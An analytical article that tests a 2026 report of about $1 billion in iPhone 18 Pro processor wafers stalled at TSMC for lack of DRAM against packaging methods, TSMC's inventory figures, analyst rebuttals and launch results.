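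Teardowns should eventually show which type of memory the A20 Pro uses. Chamberlain's (2026) September teardown for iFixit, *Inside the Tiny Unfixable Eye*, mostly covers the camera, the cooling and how hard the phones are to repair. The research firm TechInsights has also taken apart an iPhone 18 Pro Max and scheduled a webinar on its memory, suppliers and packaging for 14 October. The public summary in TechInsights' *The Apple iPhone Unveiled* names the processor, the modem and the wireless chip but not the type of memory. LPDDR5X is unconfirmed but the better guess, since most of the later leaks and the apparent source of the diagram agree on it.

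The capacity figure is also unofficial, because Apple doesn't publish the amount of RAM in its phones. Leaks put it at 12 gigabytes for the Pro models, and TrendForce's *Inside iPhone 18 Pro and Duo* (2026) repeated a report of the same amount for the iPhone Duo, which uses the same processor.

Whichever type of memory the A20 Pro needs, it almost certainly can't use the finished packages that Apple bought for the iPhone 17 Pro. Those have a 64-bit connection, and their contacts are arranged to meet the pillars of a stacked design. Apple could therefore have had memory in stock and still been short of the part it needed. If the new phone does use LPDDR5X, a supplier might be able to put the same kind of DRAM die into the new arrangement.

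### The standard A20 and the packaging sites

The rumour that the plain A20 will stay on the older packaging came from Jukan, a tipster who posts about the chip industry. Apple had supposedly wanted the new packaging to combine more memory with faster access, and saw less reason to use it if the cheaper phone wasn't getting more memory.

That reasoning is weak, because Saleem also reported that the A20 Pro would keep WMCM without any increase in memory. A simpler explanation is cost, since the standard phone has a lower price and less need for sustained performance. If the rumour is right, TSMC could finish A20 packages before the memory arrives, which it can't do with the A20 Pro. The phone isn't out yet, so nobody has been able to check the rumour.

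TSMC's two WMCM sites are Longtan, in northern Taiwan, and Chiayi, in the south. Chiayi, which TSMC calls AP7, is the larger project. Pu expected a dedicated line there, with capacity for up to 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 110,000 to 120,000 by the end of 2027.

These are packaging wafers, which hold fewer units than silicon wafers because each package is larger than the die inside it. Apple hasn't published the package's size. If it covers 250 square millimetres, about 240 packages fit on a wafer, so the roughly 600 dies from one silicon wafer would fill two and a half packaging wafers. At that size, 50,000 packaging wafers a month would yield about 12 million packages before losses.

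However, Pu's figure was a forecast for the end of the year, and Apple needed its processors in the summer, when TSMC probably had less capacity. Some wafers could therefore have been waiting for packaging even if there had been plenty of DRAM. Someone who saw them in storage would not necessarily have known whether DRAM or packaging was holding them up.

### Can Apple still stockpile processors?

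Chip companies routinely keep finished wafers or cut dies in dry, sealed storage for months and package them when needed, a practice called die banking. This works the same way with WMCM as with InFO-PoP, so TechRadar's claim that WMCM rules out stockpiling is wrong for finished wafers. The wafers in Culpan's report would be an unplanned case of die banking.

With InFO-PoP, TSMC can finish the processor packages and store them until the memory arrives. WMCM removes that later storage stage, because no finished processor package can leave TSMC without its memory.

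An example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a batch of A20 Pro wafers is finished in week 0, when the DRAM is also due, but the DRAM arrives four weeks late. Suppose also that packaging takes two weeks under either method, which is an assumption because neither Apple nor TSMC has published a figure. The example ignores the time needed to attach a memory package in the stacked design, which is short by comparison.

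| | InFO-PoP | WMCM |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | TSMC starts packaging the processors | The wafers go into storage |
| Week 2 | Processor packages are ready and go into storage | The wafers are still in storage |
| Week 4 | DRAM arrives and goes on top, so the processors are ready for phones | DRAM arrives and packaging starts |
| Week 6 | – | Processors are ready for phones |
| Delay against the original plan (week 2) | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

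With the older method, InFO-PoP, TSMC packages the chips while it waits for memory, which cuts the four-week delay in half, while with WMCM the phone is delayed by the full four weeks. The difference equals the packaging time, so if packaging took three weeks, WMCM would delay the phone three weeks longer than InFO-PoP would have.

The extra wait could be shorter if TSMC builds the wiring first, because it could then prepare discs of redistribution layers before any DRAM arrived. After that, it would only have to place the chips, mould, finish and cut. If the chips have to be in place before the wiring is built, TSMC can do almost nothing in advance.

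The table follows one batch, but the factory produces more wafers every week, so a backlog builds while the packaging line is idle. Four weeks without DRAM would leave four weeks' worth of wafers waiting. If the line can package 25% more wafers each week than the factory produces, clearing the backlog would take 16 weeks, even with plenty of memory. With no spare capacity, the line couldn't catch up until wafer production slowed. In a stacked design, the line would have kept running during the shortage, leaving only the memory to be mounted, which is much quicker.

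Culpan described Apple and its suppliers rushing to get memory, which is less severe than a complete four-week stop. His report came out 44 days before the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale. Under the two-week assumption, DRAM that reached TSMC on the day it was published could have been in finished packages by 19 August, leaving about a month for circuit boards, final assembly and shipping. DRAM that arrived at the start of September would have been too late for launch day but in time for phones sold in October.

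## Testing the $1 billion figure against TSMC's accounts

Culpan's only public evidence for the stockpile was that TSMC's inventory days had risen by seven, to 87. On the earnings call of 16 July 2026, three weeks before Culpan's post, Huang said the rise was "primarily due to the ramp of N2 technology" (transcript in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A ramp is the period in which a factory takes a new process from small volumes to full production. Huang named no customer and did not mention DRAM in his prepared remarks.

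### What inventory days measure

Inventory days are a company's inventory divided by the average daily cost of the goods it sells. A figure of 87 means TSMC's inventory had cost as much to make as the goods it sold in an average 87 days. The figure rises if inventory grows, but also if sales slow while inventory stays the same.

Companies normally value inventory at what it cost to make, so TSMC records a wafer in its accounts at less than Apple will pay for it.

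TSMC publishes its days of inventory every quarter, but its *Operating Results Review* for the end of 2025 doesn't give the formula. Some companies divide their stock at the end of the quarter by the daily cost, and others divide the average of the opening and closing stock. The table shows both calculations, using inventories and costs from that review, the slides for TSMC's *2026 First Quarter Earnings Conference* (2026) and its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

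| Quarter | Inventory days reported by TSMC | Calculated from average stock | Calculated from closing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 83 | 76 | 76 |
| April to June 2025 | 76 | 70 | 72 |
| July to September 2025 | 74 | 68 | 66 |
| October to December 2025 | 74 | 67 | 67 |
| January to March 2026 | 80 | 70 | 73 |
| April to June 2026 | 87 | 77 | 86 |

Neither formula reproduces TSMC's figures, but the one based on average stock tracks changes in them more closely. For the latest quarter, it gives the same seven-day rise as TSMC's figures, whereas the formula based on closing stock gives a rise of 12 or 13 days. TSMC's figures are always six to ten days higher than those based on average stock, perhaps because TSMC leaves some expenses out of the daily cost.

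MacroMicro's *N2 arrives capex climbs TSMC doubles down on AI investment* (2026), an analysis of the July results, put inventory days at 76.5, up from 70.5. The average-based formula gives exactly those numbers if every quarter has 90 days. MacroMicro attributed the increase to TSMC building stock for N2 mass production in the second half of the year.

### How seven days becomes $1 billion

Anyone who listened to the July call could have turned the seven days into dollars:

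1. TSMC's revenue for the quarter was $40.2 billion, and its gross margin was 67.7%.
2. The remaining 32.3%, about $13.0 billion, is what those sales cost TSMC.
3. Spread over the 91 days of the quarter, that is about $143 million a day.
4. Seven days at $143 million come to $1.0 billion.

The result is within 1% of Culpan's figure, so he may well have reached it this way. The match isn't very strong evidence, though, because a round number like "around $1 billion" could also be a rough estimate.

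If he did multiply the extra days by the daily cost, the result doesn't measure how much inventory TSMC added, for Apple or anyone else. TSMC's balance sheet shows that inventories rose from NT$311.5 billion at the end of March to NT$385.5 billion at the end of June, an increase of NT$74 billion, or about $2.3 billion at the quarter's average exchange rate.

The shortcut misses more than half of this for two reasons. First, it is based on average inventory, which reflects only part of an increase during the quarter. Second, TSMC's costs grew by about 7% from the first quarter to the second, and a growing company needs more inventory just to keep its inventory days level. So $1.0 billion is neither the value of TSMC's inventory nor the amount by which it grew.

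### Why the match doesn't prove a stall

Even the correct figure of $2.3 billion covers everything TSMC makes for all its customers. Huang's explanation narrows it to the N2 process, but TSMC was also using N2 for products besides the A20 Pro. MacroMicro looked at the same build-up and advised investors to watch shipments of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new AI platform.

The dates don't fit well either. TSMC's second quarter ended on 30 June, five weeks before Culpan wrote that processors were sitting on the shelves. Many of the wafers for a September launch would still have been in production at the end of June, and a pile-up that started in July could not have affected the second-quarter figures.

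A production ramp also raises inventory when nothing is delayed. Suppose TSMC starts 10,000 N2 wafers a week, each wafer takes 16 weeks, and its cost rises steadily to $20,000 over that time. After 16 weeks there are 160,000 wafers in the factory, all still being processed. On average they are half finished and have cost $10,000 each, so TSMC has $1.6 billion of new inventory before it has sold any of the chips.

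These numbers are only illustrative, but TSMC's accounts show the pattern we would expect from a production line filling up. Work in process (partly finished goods) rose 51%, from NT$188.0 billion at the end of 2025 to NT$283.9 billion at the end of June. This increase of about $3.0 billion accounts for nearly all of the growth in TSMC's inventory over those six months. Finished goods rose by only NT$5.9 billion, and raw materials fell by about the same amount.

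This breakdown doesn't distinguish wafers moving through the factory from those waiting for DRAM. A processor wafer that still needs packaging would most naturally count as work in process too. The $1 billion stockpile Culpan described would have been about 11% of all work in process at the end of June, so the total was large enough to include it.

The wafers also may not have been in TSMC's inventory. If Apple had already taken ownership of them and left them in TSMC's storage, TSMC could have booked them as sold, and they would not show up in its inventory days or on its balance sheet.

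### Earlier ramps

Inventory days of 87 are not unusual for TSMC. The company reported 83 in early 2025, and Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025) recorded a fall of seven days to 76 the next quarter. A year later, inventory days rose by the same amount in one quarter to reach 87.

The 2026 increase also began too early for the DRAM explanation. Inventory days had already risen from 74 to 80 in the first quarter. TSMC had started volume production on N2 in late 2025, and the wafers accumulating in the line since then are a much more likely cause of that rise than a shortage of memory for a phone due in September.

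The best comparison is 2023, when TSMC ramped N3, its first 3-nanometre process, and Apple used it for the iPhone 15 Pro. TSMC's inventory days were close to 100 in the middle of the year and fell to about 85 by the end, after the new chips shipped. That peak was well above the one in 2026, yet nobody reported that iPhone processors were stuck for lack of memory. The comparison is imperfect because 2023 was a weak year for the chip industry, and slow sales also raise inventory days. Still, it shows that TSMC can hold well over 87 days of inventory before an iPhone launch without any trouble in packaging.

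TSMC's days of inventory fall again as it ships wafers from a maturing process. BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025) attributed a two-day fall in the third quarter of 2025 to strong shipments of N3 and its 5-nanometre predecessor, N5.

### How large N2 was

N2 contributed 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Wafer revenue is somewhat less than total revenue because TSMC also earns money from packaging and other services, so 3% of the total, about $1.2 billion, is an upper limit for N2. A $1 billion stockpile, if valued at selling prices, would have been nearly as large as everything TSMC sold on N2 that quarter.

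*台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's 15 October call, puts N2 at 8% of third-quarter wafer revenue. Total revenue was $46.7 billion, so N2 brought in at most $3.7 billion, about three times as much as in the previous quarter. Wafers take so long to make that a large share of what TSMC sold between July and September must already have been in the factory on 30 June.

TSMC's margin forecast allows a rough estimate of what those wafers cost to make. In July Huang expected the N2 ramp to lower the company's overall gross margin by three to four percentage points in the third quarter. If N2 was 8% of sales and lowered the average by 3.5 points, its gross margin would have been about 44 points below that of TSMC's other products. Those products would have had a gross margin of about 70%, which leaves roughly 26% for N2. By this estimate, making an N2 wafer cost about three-quarters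 of its selling price, compared with a third for TSMC's products as a whole.

The real share is probably a little lower for wafers in inventory, because some ramp costs, such as those of underused machines, may never be assigned to a particular wafer. At two-thirds of the price, the N2 wafers sold in the third quarter would have cost up to $2.5 billion to make. An inventory increase of $2.3 billion in the spring therefore looks ordinary, since TSMC was preparing to sell much more of an expensive new product.

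### What happened in the third quarter

On the October call, Huang said inventory days had fallen by five to 82, mainly because wafer shipments had increased. Overall revenue in New Taiwan dollars rose 17.6% from the previous quarter to NT$1,494.2 billion, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). Gross margin slipped to 66.4%, which *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) also attributed to larger shipments of 2-nanometre chips.

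The DRAM may have arrived and the stockpile cleared. By the same method, five days at the third quarter's daily cost of $171 million would be a reduction of about $850 million, again close to Culpan's figure.

But TSMC's inventory almost certainly did not shrink. Its daily cost of sales rose by about 21% between the two quarters, while inventory days fell by only 6%. Assuming that TSMC's measure still follows average stock, as it did earlier, average inventory must have risen by roughly 14%, and the number of days fell because cost of sales grew faster. The $850 million is an artifact of the shortcut, and the $1 billion could be too.

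The October figures don't rule out a stall either. If wafers piled up in July and August and went through packaging by the middle of September, they wouldn't appear on the balance sheet at the start or end of the quarter. Huang's explanation, higher shipments, would be correct whether or not the chips had waited for memory.

Smartphone revenue may be a more direct test, because TSMC can't deliver processors it can't package. It rose by 10% from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 19% in the same quarter of 2025. It came to about $9.8 billion, slightly less than a year before, even though the newest chips were more expensive.

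A delay could have contributed to this, but there are simpler explanations. Apple launched a standard iPhone alongside the Pro models in September 2025 but not in September 2026, so it needed fewer new processors in the summer of 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had also warned in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, and expensive memory can reduce processor orders without leaving finished processors in storage.

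### How many phones $1 billion represents

Culpan did not explain what the $1 billion measured. It could be what TSMC had spent on the wafers, what Apple would pay for them, or the value of the finished processors. The number of phones affected depends heavily on which he meant.

Apple hasn't published the A20 Pro's size, so this estimate assumes a die of 100 square millimetres. A wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimetres, enough for 707 dies if they could fill the circle completely. The usual correction subtracts about 67 for the incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves 640. At a yield of 70%, 448 of them would work, and at 90%, 576 would. Culpan reported that the yield was good, so the true number is more likely to be towards the upper end.

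TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices either. Trade reports have commonly put an N2 wafer at around $30,000, though Apple may pay less as a large early customer. The $30,000 figure is about three and a half times TSMC's average revenue per wafer, which was $8,600 in the first quarter of 2026. The difference is plausible because the average includes much older and cheaper processes.

The $20,000 cost below is two-thirds of that price. For a finished processor, the table adds an assumed $10 for packaging and testing and $216 for memory, the SemiAnalysis price after the second-quarter increase.

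| What the $1 billion measures | Value used | Wafers | Phones at 70% yield | Phones at 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's cost | $20,000 a wafer | 50,000 | 22 million | 29 million |
| Price of the wafers | $30,000 a wafer | 33,000 | 15 million | 19 million |
| Finished processors with memory | $278–293 a processor | 6,000–8,000 | 3.4 million | 3.6 million |

The answers differ by a factor of eight. Yield changes the top two rows by almost 30% but hardly matters in the last one, where most of the value is in the memory. An error in the wafer price would matter about as much as an error in the yield. If Apple paid $25,000 per wafer, $1 billion at wafer prices would cover 18 to 23 million phones.

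If Apple sold the 100 to 110 million autumn phones in Culpan's production plan evenly over a year, it would need about two million A20 Pros a week. At that rate, the wafers would hold enough processors for 11 to 14 weeks of sales if the $1 billion is TSMC's cost, seven to nine weeks if it is the wafer price, and less than two weeks if it is the value of finished processors. Sales are much higher than average around a launch, so the supply would run out sooner.

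TSMC's output is a stricter test. At $30,000 per wafer, TSMC sold at most 125,000 N2 wafers in the third quarter, or about 9,500 a week across all customers. A stockpile of 33,000 wafers would equal three and a half weeks of those sales, and more weeks of sales to Apple alone. An interruption that long would be serious but possible. Some of the wafers could also have been in an ordinary queue or waiting for packaging capacity, which Wei said in July was tight enough to limit customers' growth. He was answering a question about a packaging technology that competes with TSMC's, so he may not have had phone chips in mind.

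The cost-based reading is the hardest to believe. It follows from the seven-day sum, because inventory days are calculated from costs. It would require 50,000 finished Apple wafers sitting idle on 30 June, but at the assumed price TSMC sold no more than about 40,000 N2 wafers to all its customers in the whole second quarter. Most of the extra inventory was far more likely to be unfinished wafers that TSMC was still processing for several customers.

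If Culpan's source instead meant finished processors, the stockpile was much smaller, at six to eight thousand wafers. That is less than a week of TSMC's N2 sales in the third quarter. A delay of a few days in memory deliveries could leave that many waiting. Kuo's objection that Apple and TSMC plan production around the parts they expect to have is weaker for a stockpile of this size than for one of 50,000 wafers.

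## Would Apple and TSMC have built chips without memory for them?

Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, thought Apple and TSMC would not have built chips without memory for them. He posted a rebuttal on X on 10 August 2026, five days after Culpan's newsletter came out. iPhone in Canada's *Ming-Chi Kuo Refutes Claims of Massive Apple Chip Bottleneck* quotes the main passage, in which he agreed that memory was short and wrote that Apple had "indeed scaled back its hardware shipment plans this year". But he did not believe that TSMC was holding a large stock of processors without memory.

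### Kuo's argument

Every phone needs both a processor and memory. If Apple can get memory for only ten million phones, having eleven million processors won't help it sell more. According to Kuo, Apple therefore plans its processor output at TSMC at least three months ahead, based on the memory it expects to have. He accepted that TSMC sometimes builds partly finished chips early, but saw no benefit in doing so when another part limits how many phones Apple can make. He also thought two companies so good at managing supply chains were very unlikely to make a mistake this large.

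iTiger's *Ming-Chi Kuo Dismisses Claims of Apple Chip Stockpile* gives a fuller summary, including his objections to using TSMC's inventory days as evidence. TSMC's accounts support him there.

Kuo's case against the stockpile itself is more indirect. He said his information about the cut in shipment plans came from "industry checks", meaning contacts at suppliers, and his account of Apple's planning may have the same origin. But he doesn't seem to have heard from anyone who had looked for the wafers and not found them. He inferred that they weren't there from how Apple and TSMC normally work. Culpan was reporting a specific failure, which could have happened even if Apple normally plans the way Kuo described.

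Six weeks earlier, on 28 June, Kuo had estimated that Apple's "pull-in" of A20 and A20 Pro chips would be 10% to 20% lower from the second half of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, according to Sohail (2026), in *Apple Sourcing iPhone 18 DRAM From CXMT Won’t Fix Supply*. The comparison is presumably with Apple's earlier plan. Tom's Guide's *Apple seeks RAM from blacklisted Chinese company as memory shortage impacts everything* gave the same range but described it as a cut in the number of chips produced.

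In the electronics trade, "pull-in" usually refers to the goods a customer takes delivery of. If Apple told TSMC early enough that it would take fewer chips, TSMC would have started fewer wafers and no surplus would have built up. If Apple cut the deliveries it took after TSMC had started the wafers, the surplus would have stayed at TSMC, much as Culpan described.

Culpan doesn't appear to have replied publicly, though he may have responded in a post for subscribers. On 25 August, the newest entry in *Tim Culpan Articles*, MacRumors' list of its stories about his reporting, was still the one on the original claim.

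### If the memory came late

Kuo's argument is a good reason to doubt that Apple planned a large stockpile. It is much less effective against an accidental one, which could have formed if Apple ordered processors to match the memory it expected and some of that memory arrived late or not at all.

The iPhone 18 Pro went on sale on 18 September. If assembly and shipping took a month and packaging took two weeks, TSMC needed both the finished wafers and the DRAM by about 5 August for phones sold on launch day. A wafer that takes 16 weeks to make would have had to start by about 15 April. These durations are assumptions, since neither company publishes its schedule, but other advanced chips have similar lead times. SemiAnalysis expected the first wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 AI chip to start in early 2026, ahead of a large increase in output in the second half of the year.

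So Apple had to estimate in April how much memory it would have in August, and it seems to have been optimistic. The South Korean brokerage Daishin Securities reported that Apple was hoarding mobile DRAM and had raised its iPhone target to 240 million units, according to Wccftech's *Daishin Securities*. Another report that spring, relayed by Wccftech, described Apple as "sweeping the LPDDR market" and signing long-term agreements with memory makers. By late June, Kuo was estimating a cut. Brokers' notes and supply-chain rumours aren't strong evidence, but if they're roughly right, TSMC started many of the launch wafers under the more optimistic plan.

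It is unclear how much of the expected memory Apple had under contract. Wccftech's *Apple Eyeing A Partnership With Chinese Memory Makers YMTC And CXMT* reported that Apple had secured DRAM only for the first half of 2026, and Saleem reported that shorter contracts had replaced Apple's old ones of a year or more. If Apple had no agreement for the third quarter by mid-April, TSMC was starting wafers for chips whose memory nobody had yet promised. The reports of new long-term agreements suggest that Apple did have one, but Cook didn't clear this up when an analyst asked him about such agreements in July.

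Apple could have lost memory it was counting on even if neither it nor TSMC was careless. A supplier might have given it less at the next negotiation because a cloud company had a longer contract. The A20 Pro also needs memory in a new arrangement, and new parts are more likely to run late. Or Apple may have used some of the memory in the iPhone 17, which also needs LPDDR and was selling better than Apple had forecast. Nobody has reported that any of this happened.

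Kuo's estimate gives a rough idea of how large an accidental stockpile might be. Suppose TSMC was making two million A20 Pros a week, the average rate implied by Culpan's production plan, and had 13 weeks of wafers in progress when Apple learned that its memory would fall short by 10% or 20%. The table uses the same 90% yield, wafer price and processor value as the earlier estimates.

| Memory shortfall | Surplus processors | Wafers | Value at $30,000 a wafer | Value as finished processors with memory |
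|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 million | 4,500 | $135 million | $0.7 billion |
| 20% | 5.2 million | 9,000 | $270 million | $1.4 billion |

At wafer prices, the surplus would be worth at most a little over a quarter of Culpan's $1 billion. For it to be worth that much, Apple would have had to not receive about three-quarters of the memory it expected over the 13 weeks. TSMC was probably making processors faster than average before the launch, but even at twice the average rate, more than a third of the expected memory would have had to not arrive.

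A shortfall within Kuo's own range does come to about $1 billion, though, if the chips are valued as finished processors. That is an odd way to value chips that are missing their memory, but someone counting the processors Apple couldn't use might do it. In that case, Culpan and Kuo could both be largely right about what happened.

Kuo's claim that early processors bring no benefit also depends on Apple knowing how much memory is coming. If it doesn't, a few spare processors are an inexpensive way to prepare for more memory than expected. Two million extra dies would cost Apple about $104 million at the assumed wafer price, and financing them for three months at 8% a year would cost about $2 million. Apple could still use them later, because it sells each phone for a year or more.

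Now suppose that memory for another two million phones turns up unexpectedly and Apple has no processors for them. If one buyer in ten gives up instead of waiting, and Apple makes $400 on each phone, it loses $80 million. On these assumptions, the spare dies are worth having even if the extra memory has only a one in ten chance of arriving. This justifies a modest surplus, but not tens of thousands of idle wafers.

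### The talks with CXMT

CXMT is unlikely to have been the supplier that failed to deliver Apple's memory, though some articles linked the stockpile to Apple's dealings with the company. Brecher, for example, mentioned the reported failure of their price talks immediately after describing the waiting processors.

Apple's interest became widely known on 27 June, when the Financial Times reported that it wanted US approval to buy from CXMT (Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*). On 1 July, Bloomberg reported that Apple was in talks with CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, but had not reached a deal (MacRumors, 2026, *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers*). A week later, the Financial Times reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China (Constantin, 2026, *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips*). On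 the 16-week assumption, the first launch wafers had by then been in production for 12 weeks.

CXMT's memory probably wasn't meant for the A20 Pro. PhoneArena reported that the new packaging requires months of coordination between the memory supplier and Apple's chip team, and VietNamNet described CXMT in mid-July as absent from the iPhone 18 Pro Max.

CXMT could still have helped indirectly. Apple had proposed using Chinese memory in devices for the Chinese market, which would free other suppliers' memory for products sold in the United States. But in April Apple had neither an agreement nor political approval, so ordering processors based on that plan would have been reckless.

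The price dispute became public on 6 August. MacRumors' *Apple's Bid to Use Chinese Chipmaker as Leverage Backfires* (2026), citing DigiTimes, reported that Apple had asked for a lower price on LPDDR5X and that CXMT had refused to charge less than the South Korean suppliers. US export controls keep CXMT from buying the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. By one analysis, it therefore has to process about 30% more wafers for the same output, so it had little room for a discount.

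CXMT also had little need for Apple's business, because Huawei and Xiaomi had reportedly taken most of its output under long-term contracts. Kuo had noted in June that, according to CXMT's share prospectus, its capacity was far below Chinese demand. This means CXMT did not have memory to spare for foreign customers, although TechRadar's *Apple may have a plan to 'ease frustration over price hikes'* took it to mean that CXMT did.

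MacRumors presented Apple's approach to CXMT as an attempt to push down Samsung's and SK Hynix's prices. Kuo thought Apple was more worried about getting enough memory. In July, Cook called the effect of more suppliers on prices "unclear", which fits Kuo's explanation better.

The talks may not have failed, either. On 9 August, three days after the report of the price dispute, the Wall Street Journal said they were still at an early stage, according to *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026). The Journal also reported that US rules let Apple buy standard parts from CXMT but not order custom ones, so Apple might have to redesign some products for the Chinese market.

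Meanwhile, political opposition was growing. On 29 July seven senators from both parties urged Apple to drop CXMT and YMTC, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schumer (2026). On 14 August Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the Trump administration was "not in favor" of the purchases. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* that Lutnick had no rule he could use to stop Apple from buying standard memory. According to Han (2026) in *Apple is only the test*, DigiTimes's sources were suggesting by late August that Washington might relent around a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi on 24 September. The iPhone 18 Pro went on sale six days before that date.

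Apple was evidently worried enough about memory to risk a fight in Washington. That is evidence of a shortage, which Kuo never disputed, but it is very little evidence about the wafers.

### The cost of giving up N2 capacity

Apple also had a reason to keep producing N2 wafers when it was unsure of its memory supply. TechNode reported in September 2025 that Apple had secured more than half of TSMC's N2 capacity for 2026, for the A20 and A20 Pro, the M6 chip for the MacBook Pro and a new chip for the Vision Pro headset. Apple has taken more than half of the output at the launch of each new TSMC process since the 20-nanometre generation, according to SemiAnalysis.

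N2 was close to sold out, so if Apple had given up production slots in the spring, TSMC could have offered them to AMD or MediaTek, and Apple might not have got them back in the autumn. Storing finished wafers for a few weeks costs much less than losing those slots. Apple may also have had to pay for capacity it booked and didn't use, but the terms of its agreement with TSMC aren't public.

However, if the M6 was ready for production, Apple could have kept its slots from going to a competitor by asking TSMC to start more Mac chips instead of A20 Pros. Macs need memory too, but not in the A20 Pro's package, and Apple was already struggling to make enough Macs. I therefore expect that scarce N2 capacity would make Apple slow to cut A20 Pro production, but would not make it continue for months once it knew the memory wasn't coming.

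### What Cook said was in short supply

In July, Cook blamed Apple's shortages on "advanced nodes", which are the newest chip manufacturing processes. The shortages in the June quarter had mostly affected the Mac, and the iPhone and iPad less, according to Snell's transcript.

An analyst asked Cook about the cause, and he called it "a demand forecast issue, to be candid". Apple had been getting chips delivered earlier than planned to keep up with sales, but it could not do that indefinitely. When the same analyst asked whether Apple might add a second chipmaker, Cook said the problem wasn't with a partner or supplier.

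Cook didn't say which processes he meant, but he probably meant TSMC's 3-nanometre (N3) family, which is used to make the A19 and A19 Pro in the iPhone 17 models and the versions of the M5 in most current Macs. Those lines were full. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI chips would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and that phone chips and conventional processors would use the rest.

Apple could therefore have been short of 3-nanometre chips for its current products while 2-nanometre wafers for the next iPhone waited for memory. If Cook meant this, his explanation is compatible with Culpan's report but doesn't support it.

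He may have been thinking of N2 as well, since the iPhone 18 Pro would be on sale for the last nine days of the September quarter. If so, a $1 billion surplus of A20 Pro wafers would be harder to explain. Apple might still have lacked usable N2 processors because it couldn't package them, but then memory would have been the obvious thing to blame.

Cook also had a chance to mention such a problem earlier in the call, when another analyst asked whether Apple wanted more memory suppliers to secure its supply or to limit costs. He talked mostly about costs. If DRAM had already been holding up a large part of the iPhone launch, he would presumably have known, and executives take a legal risk if they mislead investors about something that important.

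This counts somewhat against a large pile-up by the end of July. It isn't decisive, because Cook called advanced nodes the "primary" constraint, so there may be others, and Apple doesn't discuss unreleased phones on earnings calls. The new models would also contribute little to a quarter with only nine days of their sales.

Cook's explanation also raises a problem for Kuo's argument, which relied heavily on Apple and TSMC planning well. Cook had just told investors that Apple's forecast was wrong by enough to leave it short of processors. That is the opposite of having too many chips, but if Apple could misjudge demand for its own phones, it could also misjudge deliveries from memory makers during a severe shortage.

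### What each side would have to show

Culpan would need to show that A20 Pro wafers had waited longer than planned, and that DRAM was the reason. The best evidence would be a comparison of a delivery schedule from the spring with the memory that reached TSMC in June and July. A count of stored wafers wouldn't be enough, because Apple needs some stock before a launch and packaging capacity was also tight. He would also have to explain what the $1 billion measured.

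Kuo would need to show that Apple reduced its plans early enough to prevent a stockpile. His estimate dates from late June, more than two months after TSMC probably started the first launch wafers. If TSMC's records showed that it started fewer A20 Pro wafers in April and May, and the memory then arrived as expected, a large accidental stockpile would be very hard to believe.

Apple could settle much of this itself. In their letter, the senators asked whether Apple had sought extra supply or priority from American or allied memory makers during the shortage, and what the result was. They requested an answer by 21 August. A full answer would show whether Apple had failed to get memory it asked for, but connecting that failure to the wafers at TSMC would also require delivery dates.

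## What the shortage was expected to do to the iPhone launch, and what happened

Without those delivery records, the iPhone launch is the best check on Culpan's report. A serious delay at TSMC in August should have left Apple with fewer iPhones to sell in September, or made them late.

### The August predictions

The table splits Culpan's fairly mild forecast into separate predictions and adds one from MacRumors. Cult of Mac summed up the risk as "tight supply at launch".

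| Prediction | Who made it | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The phones go on sale on time | Implied by Culpan, though Brecher thought they could be late | Apple can keep its date with very little stock |
| Apple meets initial demand | Culpan, reporting the view of Apple and its assemblers | Demand could be weaker than expected |
| Shops run out | Culpan | The phone could be very popular |
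| Online delivery times lengthen quickly | Culpan | Strong demand, or a slow start for another new part, such as the camera |
| Foxconn and BYD have less time to build the phones | MacRumors | Any other late part |

iPhone shortages in September were predictable without any knowledge of the wafers at TSMC. Apple had warned on its 30 July call that shortages would get worse. On 3 August, two days before Culpan's post, *Apple's supply squeeze raises costs, reshapes sourcing* (Lee, 2026) described a "supply-driven squeeze" that could affect device launches.

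### The launch date

Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on Wednesday 9 September and began selling them on Friday 18 September. It normally opens orders a week before a phone goes on sale, which would have been 11 September. The new phones went on sale nine days after their announcement, one day sooner than the iPhone 17 Pro did in 2025.

The launch was therefore on time, and the most extreme version of the August story was wrong. By the earlier estimate, the memory in phones sold on launch day had to reach TSMC by about 5 August, the day Culpan published. Unless Apple's suppliers work much faster than that estimate assumes, TSMC must have had some DRAM for the A20 Pro by then.

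A partial shortage is still possible because Apple chooses the launch date and can start sales with whatever stock it has. It did this with the iPhone Duo in October, when the first batch sold out a week before the phone reached buyers.

### Sales in the first nine days

Apple reported its September-quarter results on 2 November. The quarter ended on 26 September (Apple, 2026), so it included nine days of iPhone 18 Pro sales, counting launch day. Newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) cited a CNBC count of eight days.

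iPhone revenue was $57.6 billion, 17.5% more than a year earlier and a record for a September quarter. Apple had forecast growth in the mid-teens, and analysts had expected $56.5 billion. The year-earlier quarter also included nine days of sales of new iPhones, and those included a standard model. In 2026 Apple beat that quarter with only the Pro models as new phones.

There could still have been a serious shortage, although this figure seems at first to rule one out. For example, if Apple had planned to sell ten million iPhone 18 Pros by 26 September at an average of $1,100 each, those sales would have brought in $11 billion. iPhone revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was about $49 billion.

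| Shortfall in iPhone 18 Pro supply | Lost revenue | Effect on iPhone growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.55 billion | 1.1 percentage points |
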